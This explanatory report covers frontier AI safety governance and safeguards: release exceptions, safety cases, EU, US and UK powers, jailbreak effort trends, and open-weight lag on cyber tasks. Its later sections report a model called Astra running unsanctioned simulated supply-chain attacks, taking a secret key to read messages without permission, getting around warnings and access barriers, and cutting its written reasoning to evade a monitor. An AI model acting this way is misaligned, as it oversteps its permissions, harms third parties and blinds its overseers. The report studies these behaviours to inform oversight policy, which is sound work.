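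OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective.

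These conditions make the exception harder to abuse, and the public admission would let critics respond. But OpenAI itself decides whether the other conditions hold. Being more protective than a rival is also easy if the rival's safeguards are as weak as some that FAR.AI tested.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, the kind of argument already proposed for safeguards against misuse. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

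The guidelines are fairly concrete. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should:

- check training tasks for flaws and avoid rewarding models that exploit them;
- track whether models recognise tests, and set levels at which this would block further work;
- stop automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions there;
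- keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter afterwards;
- have a monitoring system that can alert a person on duty and automatically halt a run.

Automatic halting would go further than the August procedure, which gave people up to 30 minutes to assess an alarm. Records that cannot be altered would help investigators after an incident, particularly if an agent had tried to hide what it did.

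The guidelines cover only RL training, not staff use or release. OpenAI also calls full safety cases an aspiration. It says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unpredicted behaviour. The requirement would restrain a company more if someone outside it could reject an inadequate safety case.

### What can governments compel?

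The European Union has the clearest legal power over a model's release. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

The power concerns access to the European market, so it would do little to stop an American company's staff from using a dangerous model internally. The Act also doesn't require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a general-purpose model. But few large developers would want to lose the European market, so the threat of a restriction could influence a release everywhere.

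California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It is one of the few laws that directly address internal use. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with registration from November 2026, according to WXXI News. Both laws rely mainly on disclosure and penalties, and neither requires state approval before release.

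The companies have room to interpret these duties. OpenAI's framework for the California and EU rules says that risk assessment "may" take place throughout a model's lifecycle, including during development.

The US federal government has relied on agreements and improvised orders. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

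Informal pressure can also delay a release. OpenAI postponed its GPT-5.6 models for some weeks after the US government raised cybersecurity concerns, according to Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. The government had already used formal powers in June, when it issued an export-control directive on Claude Fable 5.

Britain has so far relied on persuasion. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that risks were emerging earlier, during development, but said that the institute wanted to help the industry set standards, not impose requirements.

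### Should companies decide when to halt?

Companies are better placed than governments to call a halt, partly because their staff see the alarm first. In September, someone at OpenAI was reviewing an alarm within 18 minutes, far sooner than an official could have received a report and issued an order. Staff also know which work is dangerous and can stop only that part, whereas the directive on Fable 5 led Anthropic to switch the model off for every customer. A legal duty to halt after every incident might discourage companies from looking for them.

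The case for letting companies decide whether to stop is weaker when stopping would be expensive. A company that halts pays for idle staff and computers and may lose customers to a rival, while much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal from November, argues that companies too often put profit ahead of the public's safety. It calls for government agencies to define hazard levels and the safeguards each requires, and for independent examiners to work inside the companies. The proposal compares this with how the government handles nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens.

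The comparison helps more with oversight than with measurement. An inspector can weigh nuclear material, but AI developers still disagree about what a test score implies for real attacks. The proposal would give the agencies six months to publish a hazard scale, and several new models could appear in that time. Examiners could start sooner by checking simpler things, such as whether monitoring is switched on and whether a company has followed its own rules.

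They could also get information that companies are slow to provide. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and disclosed three incidents. In a follow-up letter, US Representative Casar's office complained that the company had not fully explained which period and models the runs covered, or confirmed that there had been no other incidents. Without those answers, outsiders can't tell whether three is a low number or whether the count is complete.

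Anthropic and OpenAI accept part of this argument. Anthropic says that a company can put safety ahead of speed in its own work, but that preventing an industry-wide race will require governments and developers to create a legally enforceable, verifiable mechanism. Fortune reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate the pace of development across laboratories and countries. A shared rule would also remove much of the reason for the exceptions in both companies' policies.

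An outside check would be most useful when a company wants to restart after a halt. A halt may need to begin within minutes, but restarting is seldom urgent for anyone's safety. OpenAI repaired its systems, judged the repairs adequate and resumed training after 11 days. When it announced this, METR and Redwood had not yet verified its fixes for the flaws they had found. Requiring an independent examiner to confirm the repairs first would probably have lengthened the halt, but it would also have given people outside OpenAI a better reason to believe that the repairs worked.

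## Will the safeguards hold as models become more capable?

The best-defended systems have become much harder to jailbreak, at least for biological weapons, but it is unclear whether safeguards are improving as fast as the potential harm from misuse is growing. In tests published in July 2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on cyber tasks by only four to seven months, so a safeguard on one model mostly delays misuse. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so it is harder to notice if the model works against its own safeguards.

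### Is it getting harder to break the safeguards?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has been attacking leading models since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get a universal jailbreak for the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness. The expert had to develop a new jailbreak for the later system, which took over seven hours, or roughly 40 times the effort. But the two jailbreaks worked about equally well, and by the time of the report AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

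Seven hours is less than a working day for an expert, although AISI expects a novice to take far longer. The test also measures only whether the model complies, not whether its answers are correct or a novice could use them.

Other comparisons were less encouraging. Davies (2025) gave approximate times for several of them in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI.

| Comparison | Longer time | Shorter time |
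|---|---|---|
| Same model: biological misuse and other harmful requests | 5 hours | 10 minutes |
| Recent models from different developers | 5 hours | 30 minutes |
| Successive models: biological misuse | Over 7 hours | 10 minutes |

Safeguards on open-weight models had improved much less than those on closed ones. Davies attributes the gains to companies' investment in particular defences, such as separate classifiers, and not to the models becoming more intelligent. In a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands inputs that the weaker model monitoring it does not. Developers therefore can't count on the next model to be more robust without extra work, but they can probably protect neglected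 subjects better by spending more on them.

By 2026 some developers were making that effort in cybersecurity. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so failures fell nearly fivefold. The comparison may overstate Astra's improvement, because OpenAI builds its fixed jailbreak tests from prompts that attacking models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. But half of those prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise familiar attacks. Astra also did better than its predecessors against attackers that adapted over several turns. AISI's testers took more than two days to partially jailbreak Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards in June, though that time is a poor measure of the safeguards' strength.

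Davies expects attackers to keep improving too, and thinks developers are "a long way from cracking it". His own team builds better attacks whenever defences improve, so a rise in AISI's attack times probably understates how much harder the newer system would be to break with last year's methods. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such techniques could make expert hours a poor measure of how hard a system is to break.

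The published times come from a few unnamed models, and Davies calls them a rough measure. A better test would have one team attack each developer's new flagship model with the best tools then available, and publish the hours and computing it used in each domain. If the effort required kept rising for several generations in both biology and cybersecurity, safeguards would be improving faster than the attacks on them.

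### Rarer failures with worse consequences

A safeguard can become more reliable while the risk grows. The expected harm from misuse is the number of attempts, multiplied by the chance that an attempt gets through, multiplied by the harm it then causes. With invented numbers:

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that an attempt gets through | 1% | 0.1% |
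| Average harm from each success | $1 million | $20 million |
| Expected harm | $10 million | $20 million |

Bypasses have become ten times rarer, but each does twenty times as much harm, so the risk has doubled. To keep the risk constant, a developer has to cut the bypass rate by the same factor as the harm per bypass rises. A more capable model may also attract more attempts, which would require a further cut.

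OpenAI's refusal figures give one of these factors for a particular set of attacks. If failures fell nearly fivefold, the expected harm per attempt fell too, unless a successful attacker can do about five times as much damage with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. There is no good measurement of the second factor, the damage a successful attacker can do.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows why it is hard to estimate how much more damage a more capable model could do. On the company's shorter tests, success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with Astra, and success at simulated network attacks rose from 94% to 100%. Success at evasion barely changed, from 51% to 52%. If defenders can still detect an intruder about as easily as before, the damage may grow less than the other scores suggest. But harm can also jump suddenly when a model goes from completing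 nine of an attack's ten steps to completing all ten, because the attack no longer needs a skilled person to do the last one.

AISI's figures are weak evidence that safeguards are improving faster than capabilities. The time AISI needed to jailbreak a leading model's biological safeguards rose about fortyfold between two systems released six months apart. In its 2025 report, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete half the time was doubling roughly every eight months, or growing about 70% in six months. But the first figure is about biological safeguards and the second is about cyber capability, and neither attack time nor task length is proportional to harm. By May 2026, AISI was also reporting that task length doubled every few months and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

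### Astra with its classifiers off

AISI reported on 28 September 2026 that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems depend on. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were turned off for these tests.

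Nobody had asked Astra to carry out the attacks. AISI gave it a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the results of every action, so Astra could not reach a real network. Its simulated actions included creating false identities and contributing malicious code to an open-source project outside the exercise. Astra often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

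In OpenAI's system card, the rate fell from 12% (60 of 499 runs) when the instructions did not mention internet access to 0.4% (2 of 500) when they more explicitly ruled it out. The 12% presumably differs from the 29.2% because the two figures come from different versions of the test or different ways of counting. An operator who foresees the problem can apparently prevent most of it with a sentence or two of instructions, but operators won't foresee every case.

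AISI switches off the cyber classifiers to measure what the underlying model can do, as OpenAI explains in its account of an earlier test. The 29.2% is therefore not a rate for the released product, which has those classifiers and a separate monitor that can stop unauthorised actions. It is also not a jailbreak success rate, because no user was trying to defeat a safeguard.

The released system's rate of completed attacks would be the model's rate multiplied by the share of attacks that the remaining safeguards miss. If they missed 10% of GPT-5.6 Sol's attacks, about 0.63% of runs would end in a completed attack. To achieve the same result with Astra, they could miss only about 2.2% of attacks, a share 4.6 times smaller. The simulation doesn't show whether the safeguards are that effective.

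Astra may also have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. Its reasoning often mentioned this possibility and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the setup. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the result would be much weaker evidence of danger. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken two unsanctioned actions in a real AISI test, where it had internet access and its cyber classifiers were turned off. These cases make it harder to dismiss the simulated attacks as mere role-play.

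Testers could measure overall risk more directly by running the same tasks and jailbreak attempts against each complete released system and adding up the damage each success would have caused. If the total fell from one generation to the next, reliability would be improving faster than the harm from each failure was growing.

### Does blocking one model matter once others catch up?

A safeguard on one model does little against an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere. Sometimes that help is already available. Weaker models reproduced the behaviour that led the US government to act against Fable 5. Timm and colleagues also found that the cost of breaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold. For the newest capabilities, how much a safeguard helps depends largely on how soon open-weight models catch up.

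In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the cybersecurity capabilities of two Chinese open-weight models with those of older closed models.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 separate cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
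| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 separate cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Long simulated attacks | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's overall estimate is four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, the US testing centre, rated GLM-5.2 as similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier.

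The larger lag on long attacks may matter because a real intrusion takes many steps. One simulation has 32 steps across a network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI gives these results less weight because it used only a few such networks, and a stall could reflect either poor hacking or poor planning. The networks also had no active defenders, so the tests probably overstate how far any of the models would get against a well-protected company.

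Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one long run cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers who wait a few months may therefore get the capability without the safeguards and at a lower price.

The gap between open-weight and closed models could widen again. AISI's comparison only covers closed models up to February 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match those advances as quickly. Its later joint assessment with CAISI found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, still trailed the leading US closed models on cyber tasks.

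*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that limits on access fail once capabilities spread. Even a closed model can leak, or another developer can build an equivalent, so restricting one company's product does little to reduce misuse overall. The paper focuses mainly on criminals who attack thousands of targets for profit. They don't need a reliable model. If an automated attempt costs $2 and one target in 1,000 yields $5,000, attacking 10,000 targets costs $20,000 and brings in about $50,000 (again, the numbers are invented). Neglected software that was never worth an expert's time then becomes worth attacking.

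AISI expects the cost of building a model with any given capability to keep falling, which makes it increasingly hard to ensure that every such model has safeguards. But strong safeguards on the leading models can still give defenders a head start, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", and governments can use that time to prepare rules.

The two positions overlap. Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build AI agents that can attack, confine them to audited test networks, and use what they learn to train agents that can only defend. That plan also depends on restricting access, at least long enough for defenders to apply the lessons. Their argument shows that a restriction can't protect people indefinitely, but several months of protection could still be useful.

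The value of the delay depends on how quickly defenders can fix their systems, so shortening it hurts the slowest defenders most. The developers of a popular browser can repair a flaw and distribute the update well within four months. The owner of an old industrial controller may never install an update, and Zhuo and colleagues expect attackers to exploit such barely maintained equipment.

AISI's lag figures cover only cybersecurity, and the lag in biology may differ. Open-weight developers could lengthen that lag by filtering their training data, although further training can restore what they removed. Restrictions on specialised biological tools could also be undermined if coding agents can rebuild published tools from limited information, which AISI has begun to test.

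Incident records could help test the value of delay. Investigators would need to know when a closed model first showed a capability, when an open-weight model matched it, and how many vulnerable systems owners repaired in between. If attacks using that capability became common only after the open-weight model matched it, the restriction probably delayed them. If they were common earlier, attackers had found a way around the restriction or hadn't needed the model.

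### What if the model works against the safeguard?

Request filters and identity checks are aimed at users, so they don't help much when a trusted employee makes a harmless request and the model does something harmful while carrying it out.

In one of OpenAI's simulations of coding work, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from the service's settings and used it to read messages, without asking permission. The user's request was innocent, so a request filter would have had no reason to block it.

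A classifier that checks answers covers part of the gap, because it can flag attack code whether the user or the model chose to write it. It is less likely to catch a model that exceeds its permissions or deliberately does poor work. OpenAI also has monitors read Astra's actions and chain of thought to detect such behaviour. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it may ask the user to review the action. This review works if the user wants to stay within the rules, but a user who wanted the attack could approve it.

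These monitors depend on monitorability, or how well misbehaviour can be detected from what a model writes and does. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that detection also got worse at most output lengths for monitors that could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI relies on this kind of monitor for Astra, so the decline affects the protection customers have.

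Astra can also do more without writing its reasoning down. AISI's tests suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may have become about ten times longer. When the reasoning isn't written down, a monitor can check only Astra's actions. In one test, Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning after learning that a monitor was reading it, and occasionally escaped detection as a result.

There are still limits on what Astra can hide. OpenAI found no sign that it can conceal necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so misbehaviour that required long thought would probably leave traces. Monitors can also recognise many highly destructive acts from the actions alone, but they have much more difficulty telling deliberately poor work from an honest mistake.

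Forkast, a news site, blames Astra's architecture for making the model's internal traces less legible. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes do not explain one part of the problem, Astra's greater control over its reasoning text. It reports that this control grew during reinforcement learning, and says it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning text directly. It is still investigating. If training is the cause, OpenAI may be able to reverse the trend in a later model.

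OpenAI released Astra partly because the model behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in alignment tests.

| Test, without production safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously attacked planted, off-limits systems during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

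The last row is weaker evidence than the other three, because OpenAI identified those cases by having a monitor judge the model's reasoning. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, the monitor could flag it less often even if it behaves no better. The other three tests depend on what the model did, although models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. But AISI's simulation, in which Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, shows that good behaviour in one difficult hacking exercise doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

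Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors or sandbag comes from tests in which OpenAI told or encouraged it to do so. As of its 2025 report, AISI had not seen any model sandbag spontaneously. A company could reasonably place some trust in a model it judges to be well behaved, but this would be riskier when the monitors that should correct a mistaken judgement are getting weaker.

OpenAI is looking for alternatives, including monitors that read a model's activations. In AISI's tests on small models, monitors of this kind, called probes, detected deliberate underperformance well on both easy and hard tasks, while monitors that read text did worse as tasks got harder. Both methods were less accurate in a larger model using software tools. AISI also warned in November 2026 that the way evaluators choose simulated attacks can make a monitor seem more reliable than it is.

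OpenAI says that monitoring can't replace good alignment. If later models become harder to monitor at a similar rate, it expects soon to have much less confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. The next few generations should show whether Astra was an exception, if OpenAI repeats the same tests and lets outsiders choose some of the misbehaviour planted for the monitors to find. One confirmed case of a model evading a monitor without instruction, in real work, would show that this can happen outside a test. Finding no such cases would be reassuring only if the monitors had been catching most of the planted misbehaviour.
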